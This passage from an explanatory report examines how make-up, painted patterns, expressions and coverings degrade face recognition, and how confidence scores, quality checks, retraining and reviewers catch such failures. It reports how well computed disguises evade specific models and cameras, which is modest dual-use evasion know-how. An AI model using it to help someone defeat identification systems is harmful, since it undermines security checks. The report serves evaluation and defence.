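Random make-up lowered the rate by about 14 percentage points, and computed make-up lowered it by about 46. Wearing make-up of any kind could therefore account for roughly 30 percent of the computed make-up's effect, while the rest depended on where the make-up was applied and how it looked.

The difference is larger when counting people rather than frames. The system raised an alert once it identified somebody in seven frames. In a walk with 100 usable frames, the average rates correspond to about 48 identifications without make-up, 34 with random make-up and 1 with computed make-up. The first two are well above seven, so random make-up made most frames harder to identify but did not hide the person.

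Averages also hide large differences between participants. For one woman, random make-up alone reduced the rate from 34.7 to 4.4 percent, and neither camera raised an alert. For another, it increased the rate from 49.5 to 54.5 percent. Each participant walked only once in each condition, so some of this variation may come from how they happened to walk.

In edited frontal photographs, random make-up fooled the target for none of the 20 participants, and computed make-up fooled it for all of them. Random make-up probably had an effect in the corridor because the system missed more than half of the frames there even without make-up, so many of the frames it did identify may have been only just above the threshold. This low baseline also helps explain why computed make-up lost so little of its effect on real faces.

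Guetta and colleagues did not test make-up by an artist who was trying to hide somebody's identity without help from a computer model. Such an artist might do much better than random make-up, so the difference between 33.73 and 1.22 percent measures only how much computed make-up improves on random make-up.

### One painted pattern for every face

The make-up in the corridor was different for each person. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for a single pattern of stripes or chevrons that would work on anybody. Their software adjusted only the colours, width and angle. This keeps the pattern simple enough to paint but leaves far fewer possibilities than choosing every pixel.

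They painted the patterns on 20 people of varied ethnicity and took 1,120 photographs, in five poses and at two distances.

The table shows how often, in percent, seven of the ten models recognised two photographs as the same person. The last column gives the results for the same chevrons on pictures from an image generator, which the team had used to predict the effect of real paint.

| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Computed chevrons | Computed chevrons, generated pictures |
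|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (trained on VGGFace2) | 99.5 | 90.8 | 48.7 | 16.2 |
| FaceNet (trained on CASIA-WebFace) | 98.6 | 90.0 | 55.3 | 3.5 |
| IResNet50 | 99.4 | 95.7 | 80.1 | 31.0 |
| TransFace | 100 | 97.1 | 90.7 | 49.7 |
| EdgeFace | 100 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 44.2 |
| IResNet100 | 100 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 11.7 |
| IResNet18 | 100 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 16.8 |
| Average of all ten | 99.5 | 94.9 | 80.2 | 26.2 |

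On real faces, the computed chevrons caused about four times as many errors as the random pattern (19.8 versus 5.1 percent). Five of the ten models were still right more than 90 percent of the time, and the chevrons had a much weaker effect than they had on the generated pictures.

Paint may not be the only reason for that gap. The team photographed each participant on a single day, in consistent light, and set the models' thresholds using the unpainted photographs. The paint clearly lowered the similarity scores, but often not below the threshold. The generated pictures came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, where two photographs of one person can differ much more.

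Tests on the generated pictures were also a poor guide to which models were vulnerable on real faces. Of the ten models, IResNet100 was the third least resistant on the generated pictures but the second most resistant on real faces. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that vision transformers, a newer type of network that includes TransFace and EdgeFace, resist the patterns better than convolutional networks. That was true on the generated pictures, but the two most resistant models on real faces, IResNet18 and IResNet100, were both convolutional.

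Patterns transferred well between models in the digital tests. Chevrons computed against TransFace lowered IResNet50's accuracy to 53 percent, while those computed against IResNet50 itself lowered it only to 64 percent. The software had so few settings to adjust that it probably got stuck on a mediocre pattern when working against IResNet50.

Several participants said their phones would not unlock while they wore a computed pattern. The paper doesn't report how many, or whether the random pattern had the same effect, so this is only weak evidence that stricter systems may fail more often.

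### How much computed patterns matter

Petrelli and colleagues argue that research on disguises has focused too much on computation. Computed patterns require expertise that most people lack, and researchers often test them on photographs of people facing the camera in good light. An activist who wants to avoid recognition is more likely to wear a scarf. In the team's own laboratory trials, a painted geometric design worked without any computation.

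Ordinary scarves can cause more failures than computed disguises because more people wear them. If 10,000 people a day use a face-recognition entrance, 500 of them wear scarves, and the system rejects a tenth of the scarf wearers, it rejects 50 people. One visitor with a perfect computed disguise adds a single failure. But at a station where police are looking for one wanted man, the visitor in the disguise may be the only person the system needed to find, and he has a strong reason to prepare.

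Petrelli and colleagues also point out that their make-up, projected face and printed mask failed, although published computed versions had succeeded. This is weak evidence against the published results, because the team never rebuilt the computed patterns. They infer that the earlier versions may have worked because their makers had aimed them at known weaknesses of the software. The random make-up in the corridor supports that explanation.

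Their criticism of unrealistic tests is fair for much of the field, including the tests of the 2016 glasses. They write that they found no study that tried to reproduce real surroundings and behaviour as theirs did. But Guetta and colleagues had come close in 2021, when they had people walk past two cameras at different angles and in different light. The computed make-up in that study worked very well.

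Lack of expertise is also less of a barrier if one person can compute a pattern for many others. Sharif and colleagues computed ten pairs of glasses from photographs of 100 people. In edited photographs, at least one of the ten pairs worked for 92 to 94 percent of people whose photographs the software had not used. Borsukiewicz and colleagues' chevrons need no adjustment for the wearer. So far, though, the shared pattern that researchers have tested on real faces is much weaker than the personal make-up. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also acknowledge that covering the face would usually be simpler and hide a person better.

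Make-up computed to fool a particular model matters most where a covered face would attract attention and the person has a strong motive, such as at an airport with a watchlist. For a phone or an age check, improvised changes are probably the more common problem. To compare computed and improvised make-up directly, the same people would need to walk past the same cameras wearing random make-up, an artist's best attempt at a disguise and the computed pattern.

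## Whether confidence scores, quality checks and retraining catch these failures

A grimace, a scarf or a computed pattern does less harm if the system flags the photograph as doubtful instead of returning a wrong answer, because the system's owner can then ask for another picture or an identity document. Confidence scores and quality checks can both flag doubtful photographs, but they miss many errors and reject people whom the system would have classified correctly. Retraining, video, liveness checks and human review each help with some of the remaining failures.

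### When confidence matches accuracy

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. The usual measure of disagreement is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Testers sort the answers into $B$ groups by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of the group's answers that are right, and $\text{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence.

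Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs of people, 50 of which show the person with a prop, such as a scarf or a phone. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume it gives every answer a confidence of either 0.99 or 0.80.

| Photographs | Right at confidence 0.99 | Right at confidence 0.80 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 921 of 931 | 19 of 19 | 0.005 |
| With props | 5 of 10 | 20 of 40 | 0.34 |
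| All | 926 of 941 | 39 of 59 | 0.014 |

The classifier is right about only half of the people with props, even when its confidence is 0.99. The expected calibration error (ECE) for the whole set is still very low, at 0.014, because ordinary photographs outnumber the others by 19 to 1 and dominate the average.

Developers can correct confidence scores after training. A common method, *temperature scaling*, divides every raw score by the same number $T$ before applying softmax. If the raw scores for two labels differ by 4, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.88. Developers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled photographs. If nearly all of those are ordinary, the correction suits ordinary photographs and makes no extra allowance for a half-covered face. With two labels, temperature scaling also leaves the photographs in the same order of confidence, so a system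 that rejects the least confident 5 percent will still reject the same ones.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularized temperature scaling with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that the deep networks of the time were more accurate than older, smaller ones but badly overconfident. On a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories, temperature scaling cut a 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5 percent to 1.3 percent.

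Those test pictures were of the same kind as the ones used to choose the temperature. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues added blur, noise and other damage at increasing strengths. Calibration got worse as the damage increased, even with correction, and good calibration on clean pictures didn't guarantee good calibration on damaged ones. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked best, but it takes several times as much computation.

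Neither study used faces. For face comparison, recent work has looked at calibration in court evidence, where an expert may convert a similarity score $s$ into a *likelihood ratio*:

$$\text{LR}(s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{same person})}{p(s \mid \text{different people})}$$

A likelihood ratio of 100 should mean that a similarity score is 100 times as common when two photographs show the same person as when they show different people. The ratio for a given score depends on the kind of photograph. Suppose that among passport photographs, a similarity of about 0.35 occurs in 1 percent of same-person comparisons and 1 percent of different-person comparisons. The ratio is 1, so the score is no evidence either way. Among stills from security cameras, true matches tend to score lower, so the same score might occur in 10 percent of same-person comparisons and 1 percent of different-person comparisons,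 which gives a ratio of 10.

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) examines eight recognition systems, including a commercial one that forensic examiners use, on material ranging from passport photographs to security-camera stills and video. It sets a separate threshold for each type of material, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Separate thresholds are sensible for the reason given in the example, but passport photographs and camera stills are easy to tell apart. A system that compares faces in the street would also have to detect which faces are in shadow or partly covered before applying the right conversion.

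Most of the experiments on smiles, shadows and props measured errors or changes in score, not calibration. They show that wrong answers become more common, but usually not how many of them come with high confidence. That number determines how much a system can gain by rejecting low-confidence answers.

### Turning away doubtful photographs

In the invented example, the owner could reject every answer with a confidence below 0.90. This removes 59 answers: 20 wrong and 20 right for people with props, and 19 right for people without props. Errors fall from 35 in 1,000 photographs (3.5 percent) to 15 in the 941 the system still accepts (1.6 percent).

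The system now rejects 80 percent of the people with props and 2 percent of everyone else. It had been right about 39 of the 59 people it rejects. Of the ten people with props it still accepts, it gets five wrong, the same proportion as before. Rejecting 40 of the prop photographs at random would, on average, have removed as many errors. The confidence score detected props but did not show which answers were right. Error rates fell because the system accepted fewer people with props.

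All 15 remaining errors have a confidence of 0.99, so no threshold can remove them without also rejecting nearly everyone. Deliberate changes can also cause high-confidence errors. Some of the printed glasses that Sharif and colleagues tested made a network identify the wrong person with confidence above 0.90.

The effect of rejecting a picture depends on what happens next. A phone user enters a passcode instead, which takes a few seconds. A website with an age limit may require an identity document, which shuts out adults who have none or don't want to upload one. A camera system used to find wanted people usually has no second step. If it discards a doubtful picture, the person walks on unidentified, so a disguise can work just by making the picture doubtful.

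Face comparison also has no obvious score for rejecting poor photographs, since a low similarity score can mean either a different person or a poor photograph of the right person. Developers therefore calculate a *quality score* from each photograph alone, before any comparison. *FROQ* (2025) explains that a system can reject or retake photographs that score below a quality threshold.

One method, SER-FIQ, runs a photograph through the recognition network several times, each time with random parts switched off. According to *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026), it treats close agreement between the resulting embeddings as a sign of quality. *FROQ* needs only one pass, because it estimates quality from the network's internal representations. Both should work well for blurred or dark photographs, which give the network little information. They may work less well for a sharp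 photograph of a painted face, which could produce embeddings that agree with each other but are far from the person's stored one.

### Quality checks for passport photographs

Other checks measure specific defects. The international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5, *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025), defines an overall quality score and about twenty components, some of which correspond directly to the changes that lower a recognition score.

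| Change | Relevant components |
|---|---|
| Smile, scream or grimace | Expression neutrality, mouth closed, eyes open |
| Shadow or harsh light | Illumination uniformity, under-exposure, over-exposure |
| Sunglasses, scarf or hand | Eyes visible, mouth occlusion, face occlusion |
| Drawn stubble or make-up | None specifically |

The standard's reference implementation is a free program called Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ). Germany's Federal Office for Information Security developed it, and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's large border databases, helps maintain it. According to *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ* (Busch, 2026), the program finds the face, locates 98 landmarks, rotates the image to level the eyes and marks any covered parts of the face. To check whether the mouth is closed, it divides the largest gap between the lips by the distance from the midpoint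 between the eyes to the chin. If a scream parts the lips by 35 millimetres and the distance to the chin is 140 millimetres, the result is 0.25.

The overall score runs from 0 to 100 and comes from a neural network called MagFace. Busch shows example photographs with scores of 84, 61, 26 and 7. The overall score can help an operator decide whether to keep a picture, but only the component scores show the person photographed what to change.

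OFIQ treats anything opaque in front of the face as a covering. eu-LISA's FAQ, *OFIQ*, includes spectacle frames, dark lenses and strong reflections, but excludes clear lenses, beards and moustaches. Facial hair has to be exempt because people with beards need passports, but the exemption also means that this check won't flag a photo of a child with a drawn moustache if the program classifies the drawing as hair.

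These checks suit passport photographs because a person whose picture fails can close their mouth or take off their sunglasses while still in front of the camera. The effort is worthwhile because the picture may be in use for ten years, and a good one improves every later comparison. However, ISO/IEC notes that many offices send the photograph to a server for checking after the person has left, so a retake means another appointment hours or days later.

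Retaking a photograph doesn't help everyone. ISO/IEC distinguishes changeable causes of poor quality, such as an exaggerated expression or hair across an eye, from lasting ones, such as scars and skin conditions. Someone with a facial injury could fail the same check at every attempt, and would be permanently excluded unless an operator had a way to accept the photograph anyway.

According to eu-LISA, the developers designed OFIQ for three uses: photographs for identity documents, photographs for enrolment in a database, and live photographs for immediate comparison with a stored one. A border gate fits the third use, and travellers there have a reason to cooperate, but nobody can ask a passer-by to face a street camera with a neutral expression. The survey behind OFIQ also focused on border checks, since Merkle and colleagues wrote it for a project on the Entry/Exit System, which has registered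 travellers at Europe's external Schengen borders since October 2025.

eu-LISA adds that the program is flexible enough for other uses, such as supporting facial examiners. A street camera could use quality scores to choose among several pictures of one person, but a strict minimum would discard much of what it records. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* introduces a separate dataset and model for surveillance pictures. The older datasets that it lists include several from the internet and one from a professional camera.

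### How well OFIQ predicts errors

Researchers test a quality score by discarding the photographs it ranks lowest and recalculating the false non-match rate (FNMR). If a system rejects 5 percent of true matches, a perfect score would bring the FNMR to zero after discarding those 5 percent, while a useless score would leave it at 5 percent however many photographs were discarded. The plot of FNMR against the share discarded is called an *error-versus-discard curve*.

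The invented classifier can be judged the same way. Rejecting 5.9 percent of photographs cut its error rate from 3.5 to 1.6 percent. With a perfect confidence score, rejecting only the 3.5 percent it misclassified would have cut the error rate to zero.

Busch, who leads meetings of OFIQ's user group, reports that OFIQ has the best such curves in a test by NIST. But a study for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested OFIQ with 16 commercial recognition systems and found that the overall score had "extremely limited utility" for the department's purposes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases*. Filtering by the score did not substantially reduce errors, the systems accurately matched faces that OFIQ had scored very low, and retaking a picture sometimes brought no significant gain.

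Busch replied that the size of the DHS dataset and the choice of recognition systems make the study less relevant to OFIQ's users, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*. Both findings could be correct. A quality score predicts difficulty for recognition systems in general, but a photograph that one system fails on may be easy for another, as with screams. If a strong commercial system rarely fails on the photographs that OFIQ scores low, discarding them mostly removes correct matches. An owner should therefore draw the curve with their own system and photographs before setting a minimum score.

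The standard sets no thresholds. eu-LISA says a technical report in preparation will recommend values for each use. Until then, two offices that follow the standard can accept very different photographs.

NIST's test provides little evidence about some of the changes that matter here. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2025) lists 12,000 pictures for measuring a sideways tilt of the head but only 30 for covered faces. It lists no measures for neutral expression or uniform lighting, so a high rank in this test isn't evidence that a program assesses grimaces or side light well.

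Yang and colleagues also warn that a quality threshold could reject some demographic groups more often than others. Exposure is one risk, because the same shadow can leave darker skin under-exposed but not lighter skin. eu-LISA calls demographic variation in the exposure measures a known fact and says that OFIQ 2, planned for 2027, will use new algorithms. Busch and colleagues have photographed people at five exposure levels and measured their skin colour with a handheld instrument, which lets researchers distinguish a badly exposed photograph of light skin from a well-exposed photograph of dark skin.

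### Training on altered pictures

Unlike quality checks, retraining changes the recognition network or the classifier on top of it. It adds pictures that the original training data lacked, such as faces with scarves or drawn beards, so that these cause fewer errors. Developers reduced errors on masked faces this way during the pandemic, and a small number of altered photographs helped age classifiers withstand drawn stubble. But both tests used changes that the developers had prepared for.

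In 2023, *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, by Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, tested how classifiers handle changes that were absent from training. The team wanted to improve the filters that keep banned pictures off websites, and used photographs of animals and objects instead of faces. They altered each photograph in 22 ways, including patches, overlaid text, colour patterns and warping. The changes were severe, but the team aimed to keep at least 48 of 50 sample pictures recognisable to a person.

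The team let models train on 19 of the changes and kept three others for testing. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each model put in the correct category, out of 16. The last column counts a picture only if the model classified it correctly under all three test changes.

| Model | Colour pattern | Low-contrast triangles | Warped and merged into another picture | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
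| ResNet50, trained on the 19 changes | 36.1 | 22.1 | 34.7 | 5.4 |
| ResNet200, trained on the 19 changes | 48.4 | 19.5 | 37.9 | 6.6 |
| ViT-B8, trained on none of them | 86.6 | 89.3 | 71.5 | 61.9 |

The two ResNet models were right for 81 to 95 percent of pictures with the changes they had trained on. But someone who could choose among the three unfamiliar changes could have fooled ResNet200 on about 93 percent of pictures. A test with only the familiar changes would have suggested that the problem was almost solved.

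Stimberg and colleagues added new kinds of change to the training set one at a time. Accuracy jumped when a new one resembled a change in the test, then stayed about the same. For example, training on overlaid text helped with colour patterns. Four training methods designed for distribution shift gave no significant improvement over ordinary training. Training models to resist tiny computed changes to the pixels made them worse at handling large, visible changes.

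ViT-B8, a vision transformer, did far better than the ResNets without training on any of the 22 changes. It differs from them in design and had trained on more pictures, so either difference, or both, could explain the result. When the team trained its own vision transformer on the altered pictures, accuracy improved clearly for two of the three changes left out of training. Training on altered pictures can therefore help with changes it didn't include, but less reliably than the results on familiar changes suggest.

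The exact percentages won't carry over to faces, because a face recognition network has to separate thousands of similar faces rather than cats from cars, and a smile is a much milder change than a picture covered in triangles. The difference between changes a network was trained on and unfamiliar ones probably does carry over, so a developer who retrains an age estimator on drawn beards should test it on a change left out of training, such as face paint or false eyelashes.

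Retraining seems to do little harm to accuracy on ordinary pictures, which rose slightly in this benchmark. Most of the effort goes into preparing altered photographs and repeating every earlier test, including the one that measures the share of adults who still pass an age check. Someone who invents a new kind of change after the model is finished may still get past it.

### Several frames instead of one

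With video, a system can handle changes that last only a moment, such as a blink, a passing shadow or a laugh, by using the best frame, averaging the scores or taking a majority vote. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.40, an account holder laughs in two of three frames, and a stranger happens to resemble the account holder in one.

| Person | Similarity in each frame | Best frame | Average | Majority vote |
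|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder | 0.30, 0.35, 0.62 | Accept | Accept (0.42) | Reject |
| Stranger | 0.10, 0.15, 0.45 | Accept | Reject (0.23) | Reject |

Scoring a video by its best frame reduces the effect of bad frames, but it also gives a stranger more chances to match. If each frame had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false match, a 50-frame video would have a 4.9 percent chance of at least one false match. Frames of the same person resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller, but the system's owner still needs to set the threshold for the whole video rather than a single frame.

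A system can use a quality score to select a frame before making any comparison, so that it doesn't pick the frame for its resemblance to the stored face. The DHS researchers were otherwise unimpressed with OFIQ but thought it might help choose among several pictures, according to Biometric Update. A blurred frame and a sharp one of the same person differ mainly in quality, so even a rough score should usually rank them correctly.

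Using video takes an extra second or two and some more computing, but it doesn't help with a change that stays the same in every frame, such as a scarf, a mask or drawn stubble. In the corridor test by Guetta and colleagues, for example, computed make-up prevented identification in nearly every frame.

### Liveness checks

Liveness checks look for signs of a copy, such as the texture of paper, the edge of a screen or a lack of depth and natural movement. They are part of *presentation-attack detection*, which also covers disguises worn to avoid recognition.

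Liveness checks mainly protect against impersonation with a copy of somebody's face. Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing* reports that in NIST's 2023 tests, combining the results of four of the best algorithms for detecting impersonation worked better than using any one of them alone, presumably because each detects some attacks that the others miss.

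How a system combines its checks affects how many honest users it refuses. Suppose four checks each wrongly flag 1 percent of real people, independently of each other. A system that refuses anyone with at least one flag would refuse 3.9 percent of real people. Requiring at least two flags lowers that to about 0.06 percent, but lets through any attack that only one check detects.

Liveness checks are not designed to stop a live person who grimaces or has a drawn moustache. A check for disguises could flag make-up or projected light, but it may also flag people wearing ordinary heavy make-up or a medical mask. Some liveness checks also miss the copies of faces they are meant to catch. The three in the reflection experiment missed most photographs shown on a laptop screen.

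### Human reviewers

A human reviewer can catch a wrong match before it leads to an arrest or lets a stranger through a gate. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how often reviewers do so. They ran four commercial algorithms on photographs of about 2,100 people and selected pairs of strangers that the algorithms would match at realistic thresholds. 801 untrained volunteers each judged nine such pairs and three true matches, without knowing what the algorithm had decided.

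| Pairs that the algorithm would match at a false match rate of | Strangers whom reviewers wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, but not 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 10,000, but not 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| 1 in 100,000, but not 1 in 1,000,000 | 21% |

The middle figure follows from the study's statistics on how well reviewers told the pairs apart. A stricter threshold leaves only strangers who look very alike, so reviewers miss a larger share of the remaining errors. Detection fell from about 91 to 79 percent, which means the share of missed errors more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues mistakenly write at one point that detection itself fell by more than half.

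A stricter threshold is still much safer overall. In 10 million comparisons between strangers, a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 10,000 false matches, and at the rates in the table, reviewers would accept roughly 880 of them. At 1 in 100,000, there are 100 false matches, and reviewers would accept about 21. Both estimates are rough because the volunteers saw the most similar pairs in each range and none from beyond 1 in 1,000,000.

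The volunteers also recognised only 67 percent of the true matches. That figure counts "I am not sure" as a rejection, and the team had chosen the true matches with the lowest scores. Volunteers may have expected the faces not to match, because three-quarters of the pairs showed different people. Even so, an untrained reviewer with a veto could undo many correct matches. Most volunteers finished their 12 pairs within ten minutes, or at most 50 seconds per pair. At that pace, reviewing 1,000 matches takes up to 14 hours.

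The share of errors that reviewers missed also depended on the algorithm. For the most similar strangers, it ranged from about 17 percent for two algorithms to about 29 percent for another. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider how well an algorithm works with human reviewers. That is reasonable, but each figure is based on only three pairs of faces, so one especially similar pair could account for much of the difference.

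All the photographs in the study showed neutral faces from the front in soft, even light. Reviewers of real cases often have worse pictures, and they usually know the software has reported a match, which may make them more willing to agree. They also see only the matches the software reports, so they can't correct a missed match, which is the error that expressions and coverings cause most often.

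## Why reported accuracy exceeds accuracy in use, and how to test for the difference

Many published accuracy figures come from photographs of neutral faces, seen from the front in soft light, like those Edakoth and colleagues showed their reviewers. Such a figure can be correct for those photographs and still be much too high for a street camera or a child's selfie. The same police software, set to the same threshold, identified 89 percent of the people on a watchlist in one recent test and 51 percent in another. Gaps like this can come from the people and places in a test, and from how testers choose, discard and count photographs.

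### One percentage for many conditions

An overall accuracy $A$ is an average over conditions, weighted by how common each condition is in the test:

$$A = \sum_{c} w_c\, a_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of photographs in condition $c$, and $a_c$ is the accuracy in that condition. The table gives an invented example.

| Condition | Share of photographs | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 photographs in the whole test |
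|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral face | 85% | 99% | 8.5 |
| Strong expression | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| Covered face | 5% | 50% | 25 |
| All | 100% | 95.7% | 43.5 |

Covered faces make up 5 percent of the photographs but cause more than half of the errors. If winter scarves raise the share of covered faces to 25 percent and lower that of neutral faces to 65 percent, the same software's overall accuracy falls to about 86 percent. At an airport that bans face coverings, its accuracy rises to 98 percent.

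These averages don't apply to someone who can choose the condition. If a person who wants to avoid recognition is free to wear a scarf, the system is right 50 percent of the time. That is the relevant figure for a security system, even if few other visitors wear scarves.

The average also gives developers little reason to work on rare conditions. Raising accuracy on neutral faces from 99 to 99.9 percent adds about 0.8 points to the overall figure, the same as raising accuracy on covered faces from 50 to 65 percent, which is probably much harder. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues point out that many modern test sets mix pose, light, expression and covering, so nobody can tell which of them caused an error.

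### Several attempts

Most tests count single attempts, but many systems let people try again. If each attempt to get past a check succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With a probability of 0.2 and three attempts, this gives 0.49.

Real attempts are not independent, because the face, the model and usually the prop are the same each time. In the extreme case, a disguise always works for 20 percent of people and never for the rest. A test of single attempts would report a 20 percent success rate, and allowing three attempts would not raise it. If the disguise instead works 40 percent of the time for half the people and never for the others, it would work at least once in three attempts for 39 percent of people.

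People can also learn from a failure. Someone who changes something after each refusal might have a 20, 30 and then 40 percent chance of success on successive attempts, which gives a 66 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The formula can therefore give a result that is too high or too low. It is safer to let volunteers make as many attempts as the real system allows and count how many succeed at least once.

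### The same people in photographs and on the street

The clearest evidence of how much the photographs matter comes from a test of NEC's NeoFace V4, the software that police in London and South Wales used. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the test, which Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) carried out. The laboratory recruited 405 people, mostly film and television extras, with some police cadets. It photographed them and had them walk through the crowd at five live police deployments in July and August 2022. It then ran the software on the photographs and the recorded video, using a database that included about 178,000 police photographs of other people.

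The software ranked the right person first in all of about 4,000 searches with still photographs, but it identified the person in 89 percent of about 4,000 walks past the cameras.

A search with a still photograph returned a ranked list with no threshold, while the video system raised an alert only for a score of at least 0.60. This difference explains very little of the gap. Only 13 of the still photographs scored below 0.653 against the right person, so the software would have recognised more than 99 percent of them even with the threshold. Most of the gap must come from conditions on the street, where faces were small, moving, turned away or hidden behind other people.

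Crowding reduced the share of people the software identified from 91 percent when the street was quieter to 85 percent when it was busier. On the busiest day, it identified 91 percent of people taller than 170 centimetres but only 77 percent of shorter people, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them.

The still photographs were easier partly because the photographers usually retook a picture if it was out of focus or the person's eyes were shut. The test also left out photographs of people in face masks. The 13 low-scoring pictures typically had reflections in glasses, or frames or shadows across the eyes. All 13 still matched the right person, but a system with a strict threshold could have rejected some.

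Even the street test was favourable in some ways. The stored photographs were at most a day or two old, and the laboratory asked people not to look down at their phones as they approached. All five days were sunny. Several people wore hats or sunglasses, but Mansfield gives no separate figure for them. The 89 percent average could therefore include a much lower rate for people in sunglasses.

### Missing faces and tuned settings

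Leaving out failures to acquire can make the worse of two systems look like the better one. Suppose two systems each process 100 photographs of people in scarves.

| System | Faces found | True matches rejected | FNMR | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 15 | 15% | 15 |
| B | 80 | 4 | 5% | 24 |

System B has a third of system A's false non-match rate (FNMR) but fails more people, because its FNMR excludes the 20 photographs that its detector removed. Its recognition network would probably have got many of those wrong. The same problem affects any test set collected with a detector, since faces that the detector missed never entered the set. Mansfield avoided it in the street test by logging every walk with a barcode, so anyone whose face the software never found counted as a miss.

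Testers can also raise a score by adjusting settings after looking at the results. In Mansfield's study, heat disabled the cameras in Cardiff, and the replacement camera recorded smaller and less frontal faces. The laboratory relaxed the detector's requirements for that video, which brought recognition back to its earlier level. It then relaxed some settings for the London videos too, and the overall rate rose from 85 to 89 percent, while false alerts rose from 10 to 12.

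The 89 percent is not a mistake, since an operator might reasonably make the same changes. But the laboratory used the same footage to choose the settings and to measure their effect, so part of the gain may not recur on another street. The risk grows with the number of settings tried, and Petrelli and colleagues ran 54 configurations on their disguises.

A threshold from a careful test can also be wrongly applied to a different product. Essex Police said it would set its threshold at 0.6 or above to treat demographic groups equally, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. That figure came from the test of NEC's software, but Essex Police used Corsight's, which scores on a different scale.

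### Small databases

A larger database raises the risk of a false match, just as more frames in a video do. With a false match rate (FMR) of $f$ and $N$ strangers in the database, the chance of at least one false match is about

$$1 - (1-f)^N$$

if the comparisons are independent. At an FMR of 1 in a million, this is 0.004 percent for 39 people, 1 percent for 10,000 people and almost 100 percent for 10 million. The owner of the largest database would need a much stricter threshold, which would reject more true matches, especially of people with covered or badly lit faces. A result from a few dozen people can't show how large that loss will be.

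### Saturated benchmarks and familiar faces

Labeled Faces in the Wild no longer separates good systems from bad ones. Its standard test has 6,000 pairs of photographs. A public network that Dai, Taha and colleagues used in their study is right for 99.82 percent of them, which leaves about 11 errors. A better network can correct only those 11, and some may be errors in the labels. The survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes the same pattern for face benchmarks generally, with scores climbing as researchers work on a test set and then leveling off.

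When accuracy is close to 100 percent, small flaws in a benchmark affect scores more than the choice of method does. One flaw is that the same celebrities appear in both training and test photographs. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) cites Wu and colleagues, who found that 47 percent of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild were also in a popular training set. This overlap raised accuracy by an average of 0.44 percentage points across five similar benchmarks, while six competing training methods differed by only 0.17 points.

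Dai and colleagues show that the effect can be far larger than half a point at a strict threshold. Testers set the threshold using the most similar pairs of photos of different people. Training lowers the similarity scores between different people in the training set, so if those people also appear in the test, the most similar pairs score lower than they otherwise would. This makes the threshold too low, so the system seems to reject few true matches.

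To measure this, Dai and colleagues kept one network fixed and removed from the test everyone their software flagged as appearing in the training photographs.

| FMR | Increase in FNMR after removing familiar people |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6.3 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.9 times |

Removing the same number of people at random did not have this effect. However, these figures come from an extreme case, because the test photographs were themselves a training collection and the software flagged 89 percent of the people in them. Dai and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of the people in IJB-C, a benchmark researchers use for testing, overlap with the same training set, so the error there is probably much smaller.

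IJB-C is also limited because it contains only 3,531 people, and comparisons that share a person are not independent. Dai and colleagues calculate that at a false match rate of 1 in a million, its comparisons between different people are equivalent to about 2.7 million independent ones. The threshold is therefore based on the equivalent of fewer than three false matches, while common rules of thumb require at least 10 or 30.

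### Why 99.9, 89 and 19 percent can all be right

Published figures for face recognition often measure different things, as these examples show.

| Test | People and pictures | Result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2023 | Police mugshots, 12 million in the database | 99.9% | Searches that returned the right entry |
| NPL, 2022 footage, stills | Volunteers, with poor pictures usually retaken | 100% | Searches that put the right person first |
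| NPL, 2022 footage, video | The same volunteers in a crowd | 89% | Walks that led to a correct alert |
| London police trials, reported in 2019 | The public | 8 of 42 (19%) | Alerts that researchers confirmed as correct |

Even within NIST's tests, error rates vary with the type of photograph. Dai and colleagues cite one network whose false non-match rate in these tests was 0.34 percent on visa photographs and 0.88 percent on border-crossing photographs, both at a false match rate of 1 in a million. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors in NIST's evaluations at about 1 in 1,000, depending on conditions. It adds that accuracy is much lower, and harder to measure, when people do not cooperate and nobody controls the setting.

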